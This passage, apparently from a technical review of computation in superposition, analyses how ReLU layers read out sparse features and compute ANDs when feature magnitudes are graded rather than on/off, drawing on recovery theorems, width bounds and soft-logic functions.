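| Uniform between 0.01 and 1 | 3,400 | 7.4 million |

In the last row, the width exceeds the number of features, so giving each feature its own dimension would use fewer dimensions. If magnitudes can be arbitrarily close to 0, no finite width satisfies the condition.

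The formula also applies to graded features in a layer that is only wide enough for on/off ones. With 2,200 dimensions and magnitudes uniform between 0.1 and 1, the readout can reliably distinguish an active feature from an absent one only if its magnitude is above about 0.61, which excludes 56% of the active features.

This first-order calculation assumes cross-talk is normally distributed, uses the average value of ‖f‖², and puts the threshold halfway between 0 and a. A higher threshold works better when k is much smaller than m, because the almost m absent features that can rise above it far outnumber the k active ones that can fall below it. For 20 active features out of one million, the best threshold cuts the required width by almost half for both on/off and graded features, so the ratio of 37 stays the same.

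The condition also concerns only whether a feature is present. With a threshold of a/2, the readout subtracts a/2 from every magnitude it detects and leaves the remaining cross-talk in the output.

### Recovery theorems for binary inputs

Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove recovery theorems for this readout, but only for inputs of 0 and 1. They count recovery as successful if the output is positive for exactly the active features, even if its values are inaccurate. They chose binary inputs because small non-zero magnitudes would make even this impossible. They regard identifying the active features as a first step towards recovering their values.

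The first result covers random inputs, in which each feature is active independently with probability p, so k = pm features are active on average. If the unit directions cover the space evenly and have small overlaps, the readout identifies the active features with high probability when k is at most of order d/log m. A second part of the theorem guarantees that every output is within δ of its true value of 0 or 1, but this reduces the permitted k by a factor of roughly δ².

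If the readout must succeed on every input with at most k active features, k can only be of order √d. Ivanitskiy and colleagues find the exact limit for equiangular tight frames, which are evenly spread sets of unit directions whose overlaps all have the same size. In one such set, with 50 features in 25 dimensions, every overlap is 1/7 or −1/7. An absent feature can receive cross-talk of up to k/7, and an active feature can lose up to (k − 1)/7. The threshold must lie between the highest total of an absent feature and the lowest total of an active one. This is possible only if (2k − 1)/7 is below 1, so at most three features can be active. For random directions, they show that k can be at least of order √(d/log m) with high probability.

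Both proofs use the binary restriction when they compare signal with cross-talk. In the random case, the bias subtracts half of ‖w_i‖² and the expected cross-talk, so the total for feature i becomes

‖w_i‖² (f_i − 1/2) + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · w_j)(f_j − p)

If f_i is 0 or 1, the first term is ±‖w_i‖²/2, so only cross-talk of at least that size can cause a mistake. If f_i is a graded feature with magnitude 0.3, the first term is negative, so the ReLU outputs 0 even without cross-talk.

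The rest of the proof, which bounds the sum, works for any independent magnitudes between 0 and 1, not only binary ones, once the mean magnitude replaces p. If active features have a magnitude of at least a, changing the 1/2 to a/2 completes the argument. The proof then also supports the minimum-magnitude condition for evenly spread directions with sufficiently small overlaps. The required width is again about 8‖f‖² ln m / a², with a slightly larger logarithm that depends on the permitted failure rate.

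In the worst case, the weakest active feature contributes a signal of a, while the features that interfere with it are at 1. The condition for 50 features in 25 dimensions becomes (2k − 1)/7 < a. With a = 0.1, it fails even for a single active feature, because a feature at full strength causes cross-talk of 1/7 in absent features, which exceeds the signal of a feature at 0.1. The permitted k shrinks in proportion to a, so the width needed for a given k grows as 1/a².

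Successful recovery in this sense can leave large errors in the values. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate their readout with six active features in the same 25 dimensions, which is above the limit of three, though the readout works for the input they chose. They use a threshold of 6/7 and multiply the outputs by 7/3 to bring them closer to 1. Each active feature receives cross-talk of 1/7 or −1/7 from each of the other five, so the positive outputs can only be 2/3, 4/3 or 2. These errors are harmless for on/off features, since any positive output stands for 1, but one could infer little about a graded feature's true magnitude from an output of 2/3.

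### Minimum signals in classical sparse recovery

The noise limit of Fletcher and colleagues also sets a minimum magnitude, but it requires the weakest feature to stand out from noise in the activations, while the ReLU readout requires it to stand out from the other features.

Wainwright (2007), in *Information-theoretic limits on sparsity recovery in the high-dimensional and noisy setting*, analysed a decoder that tries every set of k features and keeps the one that fits the measurements best. For random unit directions and noise of standard deviation σ in each activation, two conditions are sufficient, up to constant factors:

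- d is at least of order k log(m/k).
- The square of the weakest magnitude is at least of order σ² log(m − k).

Neither condition involves the strength of the other features. Total signal strength is a poor substitute for the minimum because the total can be arbitrarily large while one entry stays at its minimum, as *Information-theoretic limits on sparse signal recovery* (2008) makes explicit.

Fletcher and colleagues simulated an exhaustive search on lists of 20 features, of which at most five were active. To vary the spread of magnitudes, they made one active feature weak and gave the others the same, higher magnitude. When they kept the weak feature fixed relative to the noise and strengthened the others, the search succeeded more often. In a ReLU readout, by contrast, strengthening the other features increases the cross-talk and makes the weak one harder to detect.

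Lasso's penalty on absolute values is a closer counterpart to the ReLU's bias, because it pulls the recovered values towards 0. In *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, Wainwright (2006) therefore requires the weakest entry to be large compared with both the noise and this shrinkage. But the penalty only has to suppress noise, so it can approach 0 as the noise disappears. A ReLU's bias also has to suppress cross-talk, which remains even without noise.

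A decoder can also correct the shrinkage from lasso. Once it has identified the active features, it can ignore the other directions and refit the magnitudes by least squares, without a penalty. A single ReLU layer cannot make this correction, because it would need different weights for each set of active features.

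## Where do the constructions for computing AND rely on on/off inputs?

The readouts described so far recover features that a layer already stores. To compute, a layer has to produce new features from stored ones. Theorists mostly study AND, whose output is 1 when two features are both 1, and 0 otherwise. A language model could use AND to combine "the text is in French" with "the text is a recipe".

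For two on/off inputs x and y, one neuron is enough:

x AND y = ReLU(x + y − 1)

The sum x + y is 0, 1 or 2. The bias of −1 turns these values into −1, 0 and 1, and the ReLU turns them into 0, 0 and 1.

In the universal AND task, a single layer must compute the AND of every pair among m features. Using one neuron per pair takes m(m − 1)/2 neurons, or 499,500 for 1,000 features. Hänni and colleagues prove that far fewer can be enough when m is large and only a few features are active at once.

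### Sharing neurons between pairs

In the simplest version of the construction, each input feature has its own neuron, so the inputs are not in superposition. Each of the d neurons in the next layer connects to each input with probability p = log² m/√d. Every connection has weight 1, and every neuron has a bias of −1. A neuron's output is therefore one less than the number of active inputs connected to it, or 0 if there are none.

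To read the AND of features i and j, Hänni and colleagues average the outputs of all neurons that connect to both. There are about dp² = log⁴ m of these. The average is never below the true value, but other active features can push it too high. The size of this error depends on how many of the two features are active:

- If both are active, each neuron in the average outputs 1 plus the number of other active inputs connected to it. With k active features in total, the average error is (k − 2)p.
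- If only one is active, the bias cancels it, and the neuron outputs the number of other active inputs connected to it. The average error is (k − 1)p.
- If neither is active, the bias cancels one of the other active inputs, so a neuron gives a false output only if at least two connect to it. The average error is about k²p²/2.

The largest error is about kp = k log² m/√d, so it shrinks as the layer gets wider. Hänni and colleagues extend this from averages to a guarantee that holds for all pairs and all inputs with at most k active features. For fixed k, a width of order log⁸ m/ε² keeps every error below ε.

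This bound grows very slowly with m, but it is already large for a million features. Shi and colleagues point out that log⁸ m (base 2) is then about 25 billion. That is one twentieth of the number of pairs, but 25,000 times the number of inputs, even before multiplying by 1/ε².

### An example with eight inputs

Small cases can do much better than the general bound if we choose the subsets by hand. Fourteen neurons can compute all 28 ANDs of eight features, A to H, when at most two are active. Each neuron connects to four inputs:

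ABCD, ABEF, ABGH, ACEG, ACFH, ADEH, ADFG, BCEH, BCFG, BDEG, BDFH, CDEF, CDGH, EFGH

Every pair of letters appears in three of these subsets, and every three letters appear together in exactly one. Suppose A and B are active. The three neurons that connect to both output 2 − 1 = 1. The eight neurons that connect to only A or only B output 1 − 1 = 0. The other three connect to neither, so their total is −1, which the ReLU replaces with 0.

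| AND | Neurons averaged | Their outputs | Readout | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | ABCD, ABEF, ABGH | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and C | ABCD, ACEG, ACFH | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| C and D | ABCD, CDEF, CDGH | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| C and E | ACEG, BCEH, CDEF | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every readout is within 1/3 of its correct value, so thresholding at 1/2 recovers every AND exactly. The subsets are symmetric enough that the same holds for any two active features.

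The errors grow with the number of active features, as in the random construction. With three active features, some false readouts reach 2/3, and the cut-off must rise to about 0.8. With four, some false readouts reach 1, which is also the readout of a true AND when only two features are active, so no fixed cut-off works for all inputs.

### Inputs in superposition

If the input features are themselves in superposition, the layer has no direct access to their values. Hänni and colleagues replace each value with a linear readout, which they build into the layer's weights. Each neuron then also receives cross-talk from the absent features it connects to.

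Their theorem gives a width of order √m/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, but their abstract gives m^(2/3). For random feature directions, a rough estimate supports the larger figure. A neuron connects to about mp features, each adding cross-talk of about √(k/d) with a random sign. The total is therefore about √(mpk/d). For fixed k, this is small only when d is well above m^(2/3).

However, the theorem only requires that some suitable set of directions exists, so we can choose directions that match the neurons. If we store each feature as a 1 on every neuron it connects to and a 0 elsewhere, the stored vector already contains the sums the neurons need, and the layer only has to subtract 1 and apply the ReLU. The required width is then the same as for inputs on separate neurons. The width required for superposed inputs therefore depends heavily on how well their directions suit the computation.

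### Layers with random weights

A layer with random weights can make ANDs readable. Hänni and colleagues consider m on/off inputs on separate neurons, with at most k active. They draw the layer's weights from a bell curve centred on 0 and set all biases to 0. At a width of order 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors, every pairwise AND has a linear readout with error below ε, except with negligible probability.

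The readout for features i and j gives every neuron a coefficient of the same size. The coefficient is positive if the neuron's weights for i and j have the same sign and negative if they have opposite signs.

If feature j is absent, its weight does not affect the neuron's output, but the sign of that weight still affects the coefficient. Positive and negative contributions therefore cancel on average. If both features are present, two weights of the same sign tend to move the neuron's total further from 0 than two weights of opposite signs. The ReLU keeps the large positive totals and sets the large negative ones to 0, so neurons with matching signs have a higher average output. The readout is then positive and can be scaled to 1.

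A similar result holds for inputs in superposition. For fixed k, the number of features can be any fixed power of d, and the error is still about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain Marks's observation that linear probes can find arbitrary XORs in language models. The XOR of two features is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and a linear readout can compute it from the two features and their AND.

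### Where the proofs need 0 and 1

The on/off assumption enters these proofs in four places, and some are easier to repair than others.

The bias of −1 cancels exactly one active input, so a feature that is active alone produces no output, and the error bounds only need to include coincidences with other active features. A lone feature of magnitude 2 would leave an output of 1 in every neuron it connects to. The readout for each of its pairs would be 1, as if the second feature were present.

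The proofs also need a gap between the possible sums. Two on/off features can only add up to 0, 1 or 2, so noise of less than one half cannot make one sum look like another. With graded features, a sum of 1 could come from one feature at magnitude 1 or from two at 0.5. Hänni and colleagues discuss a related case in which an on/off feature records whether a continuous quantity is positive. Inputs just above and just below zero can be arbitrarily close together, and the output of a ReLU layer changes continuously, so no readout can be close to 1 for all the positive inputs and close to 0 for all the others.

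On/off values matter most when Hänni and colleagues move from AND to other logical functions. They write each function as a linear combination of ANDs:

- x OR y = x + y − (x AND y)
- x XOR y = x + y − 2(x AND y)
- majority of x, y, z = (x AND y) + (y AND z) + (x AND z) − 2(x AND y AND z)

An AND of n inputs needs a bias of −(n − 1) and a higher connection probability, log² m/d^(1/n). Each output of a circuit with L successive steps of two-input gates depends on at most 2^L inputs. A single layer can therefore represent the circuit by computing all ANDs of up to 2^L inputs, although the required width grows exponentially with L.

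These formulas exist because a function of n on/off inputs is defined by its values at only 2^n points. There are also 2^n possible ANDs, counting the single inputs and the constant 1, and some combination of them matches all the values. A function of graded inputs also has values between these points, and two functions that agree whenever every input is 0 or 1 can differ everywhere else.

The last assumption is in the appendix, where the proof for random weights with superposed inputs requires all input vectors to have nearly the same length. This is necessary because the readout's scale depends on how much the other active features contribute. If we scale the readout to give 1 for a true AND when ten on/off features are active, it gives about 2.8 when only the AND's two features are active. When k on/off features are active in nearly perpendicular directions, the input vector's length is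 about √k, so fixing k is enough to keep the length nearly constant, but graded features can change the length even when k is fixed.

This assumption is the easiest to remove. Hänni and colleagues add two layers that estimate the input vector's length and then add a component in a random direction to bring the length to a standard value. These layers use only the vector's length, so they do not require on/off features.

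### Computing a chosen list of ANDs

Adler and Shavit study a different task. The network has to output the AND of each of m′ chosen pairs of features, in a given order, with both inputs and outputs in superposition.

In the basic version of the construction, each output has its own code, a random set of about log m′ neurons. Each input of an AND adds 1 to every neuron in that output's code, and a bias of −1 leaves a positive value only if both inputs are present. The network then averages over each code, writes the results into a new superposed vector and removes the remaining noise with a threshold. The threshold also works only for on/off values.

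The method works well if each input is used in few ANDs. An input used in t ANDs writes to about t log m′ neurons. With d neurons in total, two such inputs share about (t log m′)²/d neurons by chance. If d is √m′ log m′ and t is m′^(1/4), they share about log m′ neurons, as many as an output's own code contains. Adler and Shavit therefore give each input with more than m′^(1/4) outputs a single code for all its ANDs, much as in the universal AND construction. ANDs that pair one of these inputs with a less-used input need a further method.

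With at most two active features, the network needs on the order of √m′ log m′ neurons in total and a constant number of layers. Allowing k active features multiplies the number of neurons by a factor of order k2^k log m.

### Does the lower bound apply to graded inputs?

Adler and Shavit use a counting argument to prove a lower bound of about √(m′ log m′) neurons. The argument needs only one set of m′ feature pairs, whose ANDs can be listed in m′! different orders, and each order counts as a separate task. Each pair has a test input in which only its two features are active, so exactly one AND is true. The position of the 1 in the output shows where that AND is in the list, so the network's outputs on all m′ test inputs reveal the whole order.

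A network design that can handle every order therefore needs different parameters for each, and nearly all orders take about log₂(m′!) bits to specify. For 1,000 outputs, this is about 8,530 bits, so a network with a single square weight matrix and four bits per parameter needs at least 47 neurons. The argument also holds if the network errs on any fixed fraction of the test inputs below one half. In that case, Adler and Shavit count only a large set of orders, any two of which differ on more than twice that fraction of the inputs.

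The universal AND layer can be much narrower than this without contradicting the bound. Shi and colleagues explain that the layer computes one fixed function, whereas the bound applies to a design that must handle a whole family of tasks. In the universal AND construction, the readout weights set which outputs appear and in what order, and these weights don't count toward the width.

The lower bound on parameters still applies to a network that also handles graded inputs, as long as its outputs match AND when the inputs are 0 or 1. Handling graded inputs only adds requirements, which cannot reduce the number of parameters the network needs.

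The counting argument also works with test inputs other than exactly 0 and 1. The active pair could have magnitudes of 0.5, for example, as long as the correct output is more than twice the permitted error, so that it cannot be confused with 0. This matters if magnitudes vary continuously and only the average error counts, because inputs of exactly 0 and 1 may then be so rare that a network could fail on all of them without raising its average error.

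Graded tasks may also need more parameters than this bound requires. If each output had to have one of 16 strengths, for example, that would add four bits per output, or 4,000 bits for 1,000 outputs.

### How the gaps between sums set the width

The bounds so far leave out constant factors. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates them for a simpler case, in which a separate threshold unit reads each AND directly from the stored vector. Here d is the vector's width, not the number of units. The m features are on/off and have random directions, and exactly k of them, chosen at random, are active. To read the AND of features i and j, a unit adds their readouts and checks whether the sum exceeds a bias θ.

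The required width depends on θ and on what we count as success. We can require the expected number of wrong outputs to go to 0 as the system grows, or use the weaker criterion that the probability of any error goes to 0. The table gives the width under both criteria as a multiple of k log m, where log is the natural logarithm.

| What must go to 0 | Bias θ | When log k is small beside log m | When m = k⁴ |
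|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors | 3/2 | 16 | 20 |
| Probability of any error | 3/2 | 8 | 18 |
| Expected number of errors | Optimised | 4 | 13.3 |
| Probability of any error | Optimised | 2 | 12.5 |

Without cross-talk, the sum of the two readouts is 0, 1 or 2. A bias of 3/2 lies halfway between 1 and 2, which leaves a margin of 1/2 on each side. Cross-talk adds an error to the sum with a standard deviation of about √(2k/d). About km pairs have exactly one active feature, and the largest of km draws from a normal distribution is about √(2 log m) standard deviations when log k is small compared with log m. The largest error is therefore about 2√(k log m/d), and keeping it below 1/2 requires a width d of about 16k log m.

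Moving the bias towards 2 nearly doubles the margin for pairs with one active feature, which cuts the width to a quarter. It also leaves little margin for pairs with two active features, but there are only about k²/2 of those, so their largest error is much smaller.

The two criteria differ because different pairs share the same readouts. If one absent feature has an unusually high readout, it can cause errors in many pairs at once. This raises the expected number of errors more than the probability of having any. Li and colleagues give an extreme example with k = 1,024 and m = k⁶⁴. All 4,096 simulated trials were free of errors, yet the expected number of errors was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹, because very rare trials would have enormous numbers of errors.

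The choice of bias also matters in more moderate cases. With k = 1,024 and m = k⁴, Li and colleagues set the width 35% above the lowest threshold. Every AND was correct in 3,984 of 4,096 trials with a nearly optimal bias, but in only two trials with a bias of 3/2.

If the output must be correct for every set of active features, the width becomes quadratic in k, as it does when reading single features. With a bias of 3/2, the width is then of order k² log m.

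The required width is proportional to the inverse square of the margin, so it depends on the gap of 1 between the clean sums. If active features can instead have any magnitude between a and 1, two weak features may add up to only 2a, while one strong feature can give 1, so the gap shrinks to 2a − 1. With a = 0.75 and a bias halfway across the gap, the margin is halved, and the width would quadruple if cross-talk stayed the same. If the magnitudes are uniformly distributed, cross-talk is slightly weaker, so the width roughly triples. If a is 0.5 or less, the gap disappears, and no cut-off on the sum can separate one active feature from two, even without cross-talk.

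Networks can save width by first rounding each feature to 0 or 1 and then computing exact ANDs from the rounded values. At m = k⁴, this takes width 4.5k log m, compared with 12.5k log m for the best direct readout in the table. Rounding graded features would remove all information about their strength before the network computes the AND.

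## What do AND and OR become when the inputs are graded?

The truth table for AND does not determine how strong the combination of two graded features should be. If "the text praises something" and "the text is about food" both have magnitude 0.5, "the text praises food" could reasonably have a magnitude of 0, 0.5 or anything in between.

### Three soft ANDs and their ORs

A soft AND is a function of graded inputs that agrees with AND when both inputs are 0 or 1. Fuzzy logic, in which truth values range from 0 to 1, has three standard soft ANDs.

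- The Łukasiewicz AND is max(0, x + y − 1).
- The product AND is xy.
- The minimum AND is min(x, y).

Each soft AND has a matching soft OR, x + y − AND(x, y). Hänni and colleagues use this formula to read OR from on/off features, so the AND a layer computes also determines its OR.

| Function | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0.2) | (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND: max(0, x + y − 1) | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| AND: xy | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0 |
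| AND: min(x, y) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| OR: min(1, x + y) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OR: x + y − xy | 0.75 | 1 | 2 |
| OR: max(x, y) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

The Łukasiewicz AND adds up how far its inputs fall short of 1, so inputs of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.7. The minimum keeps only the larger shortfall and gives 0.8. The product gives 0.72, and for inputs between 0 and 1 it lies between the other two. If the inputs were the probabilities of two events, the Łukasiewicz AND would be the smallest possible probability that both happen, the minimum would be the largest, and the product would be the probability if the events were independent. When the inputs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the Łukasiewicz AND averages 1/6, the product 1/4 and the minimum 1/3.

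All three soft ANDs give the same value in the middle column because one input there is 1. If y is an on/off feature and x lies between 0 and 1, each function returns x when y is on and 0 when y is off. The choice of soft AND therefore matters only when both inputs are graded.

XOR is more sensitive to the choice of AND, because its formula, x + y − 2(x AND y), subtracts the AND twice. When both inputs are 0.5, XOR is 1 with the Łukasiewicz AND, 0.5 with the product and 0 with the minimum.

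ReLU networks can compute the Łukasiewicz functions exactly. *Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks* (2024) builds the OR by adding the inputs and capping the sum at 1 with a small ReLU network. One ReLU is enough for the cap, since min(1, z) = 1 − ReLU(1 − z).

### What the shared-neuron layer computes

In the universal AND construction of Hänni and colleagues, the readout for a pair of features averages the neurons that connect to both. If only those two features are active, with values x and y, each of these neurons outputs ReLU(x + y − 1), the Łukasiewicz AND.

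Other active features add interference. Let r be the sum of the magnitudes of those connected to a given neuron. The neuron outputs ReLU(x + y − 1 + r), while the correct value is ReLU(x + y − 1). A ReLU never decreases and never changes faster than its input, so the error lies between 0 and r.

This is enough to extend the on/off error bound to all magnitudes between 0 and 1. For a graded input, let r₁ be the value of r for the on/off input with the same active features, all at magnitude 1. Since no magnitude exceeds 1, r is at most r₁.

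- If both features of the pair are active, the on/off error is r₁ and the graded error is at most r.
- If only one is active, the on/off neuron outputs r₁, all of it error. The graded neuron outputs ReLU(x − 1 + r), which is at most r.
- If neither is active, the on/off error is ReLU(r₁ − 1) and the graded error is ReLU(r − 1).

In every case the graded input has no more error than the on/off one. The published bound covers every on/off input with at most k active features, so it also covers every graded input with at most k, at the same width of order log⁸ m/ε². Hänni and colleagues prove only the on/off theorem, and the graded version is a short corollary that does not appear in their paper.

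In the 14-neuron example with features A to H, if A is at 0.9 and B is at 0.6, the three neurons that connect to both output 0.5, and the neurons that connect to only one output 0. The readout for "A and B" is 0.5, the correct Łukasiewicz value. The readout for "A and C" is 1/6 instead of 0, which is half the error when A and B are both at full strength.

The argument also works when the inputs are in superposition and each neuron receives linear readouts of its inputs. As with single features, graded magnitudes cannot increase the worst-case cross-talk, and the ReLU does not amplify it. Rounding can remove the remaining error for an on/off AND, but not for a graded one.

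The AND constructions that Shi and colleagues review in their September 2026 survey all assume on/off inputs. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) gives an example of graded computation on shared neurons, in which a network with 50 neurons learns to approximate the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. But each target output depends on a single feature, so the task doesn't involve combining features.

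### Weak pairs and strong single features

The bound guarantees that the layer computes the Łukasiewicz AND accurately, but a network may need a different function. The Łukasiewicz AND is 0 whenever x + y is at most 1. If the magnitudes are independent and uniform, this is true of half of all pairs in which both features are active, no matter how many neurons the layer has.

The more features an AND combines, the more often it gives 0 when all of them are active. With n inputs the bias is −(n − 1), and the sum of n uniform magnitudes exceeds n − 1 with probability 1/n!. A three-way AND therefore gives 0 for five sixths of the inputs where all three features are active, and a four-way AND gives 0 for 23 out of 24 inputs where all four are active.

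Functions built from several ANDs can also become very steep. For the majority of three features, all with the same magnitude t, the combination of ANDs that works for on/off inputs gives

3 max(0, 2t − 1) − 2 max(0, 3t − 2)

The output is 0 up to t = 1/2, rises to 1 at t = 2/3 and then stays at 1. Between these two points, an error of 0.05 in each of the three inputs changes the output by 0.3. An on/off input never falls in this range.

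A lone feature with a magnitude above 1 still produces false ANDs. Raising the bias to match the largest possible magnitude M would prevent this, but pairs would then register only if their sum exceeded M.

This trade-off is severe for magnitudes with a long tail. If they follow an exponential distribution, a bias that zeroes the output for 99% of lone features also zeroes it for 94% of active pairs. A network could instead use an extra earlier layer to cap every input at 1, computing x − ReLU(x − 1), but this would erase all differences above 1.

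### What a random layer computes

The random, bias-free layer of Hänni and colleagues gives a different soft AND. Its readout adds the activations of neurons whose weights for the two features have the same sign and subtracts the others.

Suppose that only the two features are active and the weights w₁ and w₂ come from a bell curve centred on 0. Each neuron outputs ReLU(t), with t = w₁x + w₂y. The average readout follows in three steps:

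1. Write ReLU(t) as t/2 + |t|/2. The t/2 part averages to 0, because each of its terms contains only one of the two weights, and the random sign of the other weight cancels it.
2. If the weights have the same sign, |t| is the sum of |w₁|x and |w₂|y. If they have opposite signs, |t| is the size of their difference. The sum minus this difference is twice the smaller of the two numbers.
3. The readout is therefore proportional to the average of min(|w₁|x, |w₂|y), a minimum whose inputs have been randomly rescaled. For normally distributed weights, this average is proportional to x + y − √(x² + y²).

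Scaling the result to give 1 at (1, 1) yields

(x + y − √(x² + y²)) / (2 − √2)

This is a smooth function similar to min(x, y). It equals the minimum when x = y and is up to 1.71 times the minimum when one input is much weaker than the other. It gives 0.5 at (0.5, 0.5), 0.31 at (1, 0.2), and 0 at (2, 0). Unlike the shared-neuron layer, it has an average output of zero for a lone feature of any magnitude, and it still responds to weak pairs.

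The formula is an unpublished calculation based on a lemma in the Hänni paper. In the lemma, the readout for on/off inputs is a sum over neurons, and the proof requires only that the average be 0 for a false AND and large enough for a true one. Replacing the on/off inputs in that sum with real magnitudes gives the formula.

Trained networks can learn a similar readout. The networks in *Compressed Computation* learned the all-pairs AND task from on/off inputs. In a typical neuron, each weight was either about 0.1 or about −0.25, with no evident pattern, and the readout again added neurons whose weights on the two inputs matched and subtracted the others. The paper illustrates this with a bias of 0.05 and no other active features. With graded inputs, that idealised circuit gives 0.6 at (0.5, 0.5), 0.28 at (1, 0.2) and 0 at (2, 0), so it too resembles the minimum.

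### How other active features change the scale

When other features are active, they add a random amount to each neuron's total. Its standard deviation is proportional to R, the Euclidean norm of their magnitudes. Averaging |t| over this random amount rounds off its sharp corner at 0, and the rounded curve is close to a parabola whose curvature is proportional to 1/R. The readout therefore depends on the square of w₁x + w₂y. That square contains the term 2w₁w₂xy, and the readout's signs pick out this term and cancel the rest. If R is large compared with x and y, the average readout is approximately proportional to

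xy / R

As activity increases, the random layer's AND thus changes from minimum-like to product-like, and its scale shrinks. The table shows the average readout for two features with eight others active, scaled to equal 1 when all ten have magnitude 1.

| Magnitude of the other eight | Both features at 1 | Both features at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.81 | 1.40 |
| 0.5 | 1.68 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
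| 2 | 0.53 | 0.13 |

In the first row, halving both features halves the readout, as it would for the minimum. In the last row, halving both cuts the readout to about a quarter, as it would for the product. A readout of about 0.5 can come from two full-strength features among strong ones or two half-strength features among weak ones, and a later layer cannot distinguish these cases from this readout alone.

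*Compressed Computation* finds the same dependence on activity in its trained circuit. It estimates that the readout weights must grow as √k when k on/off features are active, because the other features make matching and opposite weights harder to tell apart as k grows. In training, exactly k features were active on every input, so one scale was enough. With graded features, R varies even when k is fixed.

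### Two kinds of normalisation

There are two ways to give activation vectors the standard length that the proof for superposed inputs requires, and they affect the AND differently.

The first is to multiply the whole vector by a constant, as the normalisation layers in language models do. This cancels the change when all magnitudes double together. But it also shrinks x and y when other features become more active, so the average readout is then roughly proportional to xy/R² instead of xy/R. With on/off features, the readout of a true AND is 2.8 times as large with two active features as with ten, and rescaling raises this ratio to 6.3. Rescaling is useful when a computation depends on the strengths of features relative to everything else in the input, but it does not stabilise an AND of their actual magnitudes.

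Hänni and colleagues instead pad the input by adding length in a random direction, which leaves x and y unchanged. Their network estimates the current length by summing the outputs of a random ReLU layer, each of which is proportional to the length on average. If the target length is √10, an input with two features at 1 has a squared length of 2 and gets padding with a squared length of 8. The random layer responds to this padding as it would to eight more features at magnitude 1.

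Padding works just as well for graded features as long as no input exceeds the target length. With a target length of √10 and the scale set to give 1 at (1, 1), the random layer gives 0.24 at (0.5, 0.5) and 0.20 at (1, 0.2). The exact products are 0.25 and 0.20.

The drawback is that every input becomes as noisy as the busiest one. The readout from d random neurons has a random error of about √(5/d), compared with an average readout of 0.083 for a true AND at (1, 1). If we ignore cross-talk between the inputs, keeping the error's standard deviation to 10% of the readout takes about 72,000 neurons at (1, 1) and 1.2 million at (0.5, 0.5). The number of neurons needed for a given relative accuracy grows roughly as 1/(xy)².

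### Why ReLU layers struggle with exact products

Without padding, no linear readout from a zero-bias ReLU layer can equal xy on all inputs. Doubling every input doubles each neuron's output, and therefore every readout, but it quadruples xy. If the readout is 1 at (1, 1) with nothing else active, it must be 0.5 at (0.5, 0.5), where xy is 0.25.

Biases remove this restriction, and a good approximation needs few neurons. For x and y between 0 and 1, the average of the Łukasiewicz AND and the minimum,

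½ [max(0, x + y − 1) + min(x, y)]

is always within 1/16 of xy. Since min(x, y) = x − ReLU(x − y), this takes two ReLUs per pair if the readout also has access to x. More neurons with different biases would reduce the error further, because they approximate the curve of the product with more straight pieces.

A neuron that squares its total can do this exactly, since

xy = ¼ [(x + y)² − (x − y)²]

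Squaring also makes the random layer's average independent of the other features. If the readout multiplies each neuron's output by w₁w₂, every term except the one containing w₁w₂xy averages to zero, so the average is proportional to xy. The other features still add random error, which grows with their total squared magnitude. Hänni and colleagues take the idea for their ReLU proof from this quadratic case.

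Earlier work on graded features also used quadratic activations. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), Scherlis and colleagues studied a small number of quadratic neurons that approximately compute degree-two polynomials, which include xy. Hänni and colleagues point out that the inputs in that model are not themselves in superposition.

The informal notes that preceded the Hänni paper show that a quadratic layer can compute the ANDs of superposed features even when the number of features is exponential in √d, whereas their ReLU construction handles only about d^(3/2). According to the notes, the quadratic readouts also give products of coefficients when sparse inputs are not on/off. This is the closest thing to a published graded AND, but it does not apply to ReLU layers. Adler and Shavit set quadratic activations aside and leave open whether dropping the ReLU restriction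 would allow much smaller networks for other problems.

### Deciding whether both features are present

Sometimes a network needs only to detect whether both features are present, whatever their strengths. If active magnitudes lie between a and M, a cut-off on x + y can do this only if 2a > M, so the weakest active value must exceed half the strongest. Otherwise one strong feature can match the sum of two weak ones.

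Unequal input weights u and v do not help. To reject either feature alone at its strongest value M, the cut-off θ must be at least uM and vM, so 2θ is at least (u + v)M. To accept both features at their weakest value a, θ must be below (u + v)a. Both conditions can hold only if 2a > M. For an AND of n features, the weakest value must exceed (n − 1)/n of the strongest, which is two thirds for three features and three quarters for four.

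A version of this problem arises even with on/off features, because cross-talk makes their readouts vary. Li and colleagues show that the bias for a pairwise AND has to separate the sum of the two smallest readouts of active features from the sum of the largest active readout and the largest readout of an absent feature. If a network first identifies each feature individually, it only has to separate the smallest active readout from the largest absent one.

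A direct AND needs more width than one that identifies the features first, and the ratio between the two widths grows with the number of inputs. At m = k⁴, the ratio is 2.8 for two inputs, 5.4 for three and 9 for four. When m is much larger than any fixed power of k, the ratio approaches 1 because the absent features then dominate the error in both approaches.

Graded magnitudes increase the advantage of identifying features before computing AND. If active values lie between a and 1, the gap is 2a − 1 for a direct AND and a for identifying a single feature. Using these gaps in the same calculation multiplies the ratio of sufficient widths by (a/(2a − 1))². For pairwise ANDs at m = k⁴, the ratio rises from 2.8 to 6.3 at a = 0.75 and to 25 at a = 0.6.

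OR, which tests whether at least one feature is present, does not require the factor of two. The sum is 0 if both features are absent and at least a otherwise, so a cut-off at a/2 works for any positive a. But OR is more vulnerable to cross-talk, because the readouts of two absent features can add up to a false positive. For on/off features at m = k⁴, the formulas of Li and colleagues give a width of 24.5k log m for OR and 12.5k log m for AND. If magnitudes vary between a and 1, the gap for AND shrinks faster as a falls, and by the same calculation AND needs the larger width once a is below about 0.78.

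A network can convert each input to 0 or 1 first. A ramp that rises from 0 at a/3 to 1 at 2a/3 does this with two neurons per feature:

(3/a) [ReLU(x − a/3) − ReLU(x − 2a/3)]

It gives the right answer as long as the error in x is below a/3 and all active magnitudes are at least a. For 1,000 features this takes an extra layer of 2,000 neurons, and the shared-neuron construction can then compute the ANDs as usual.

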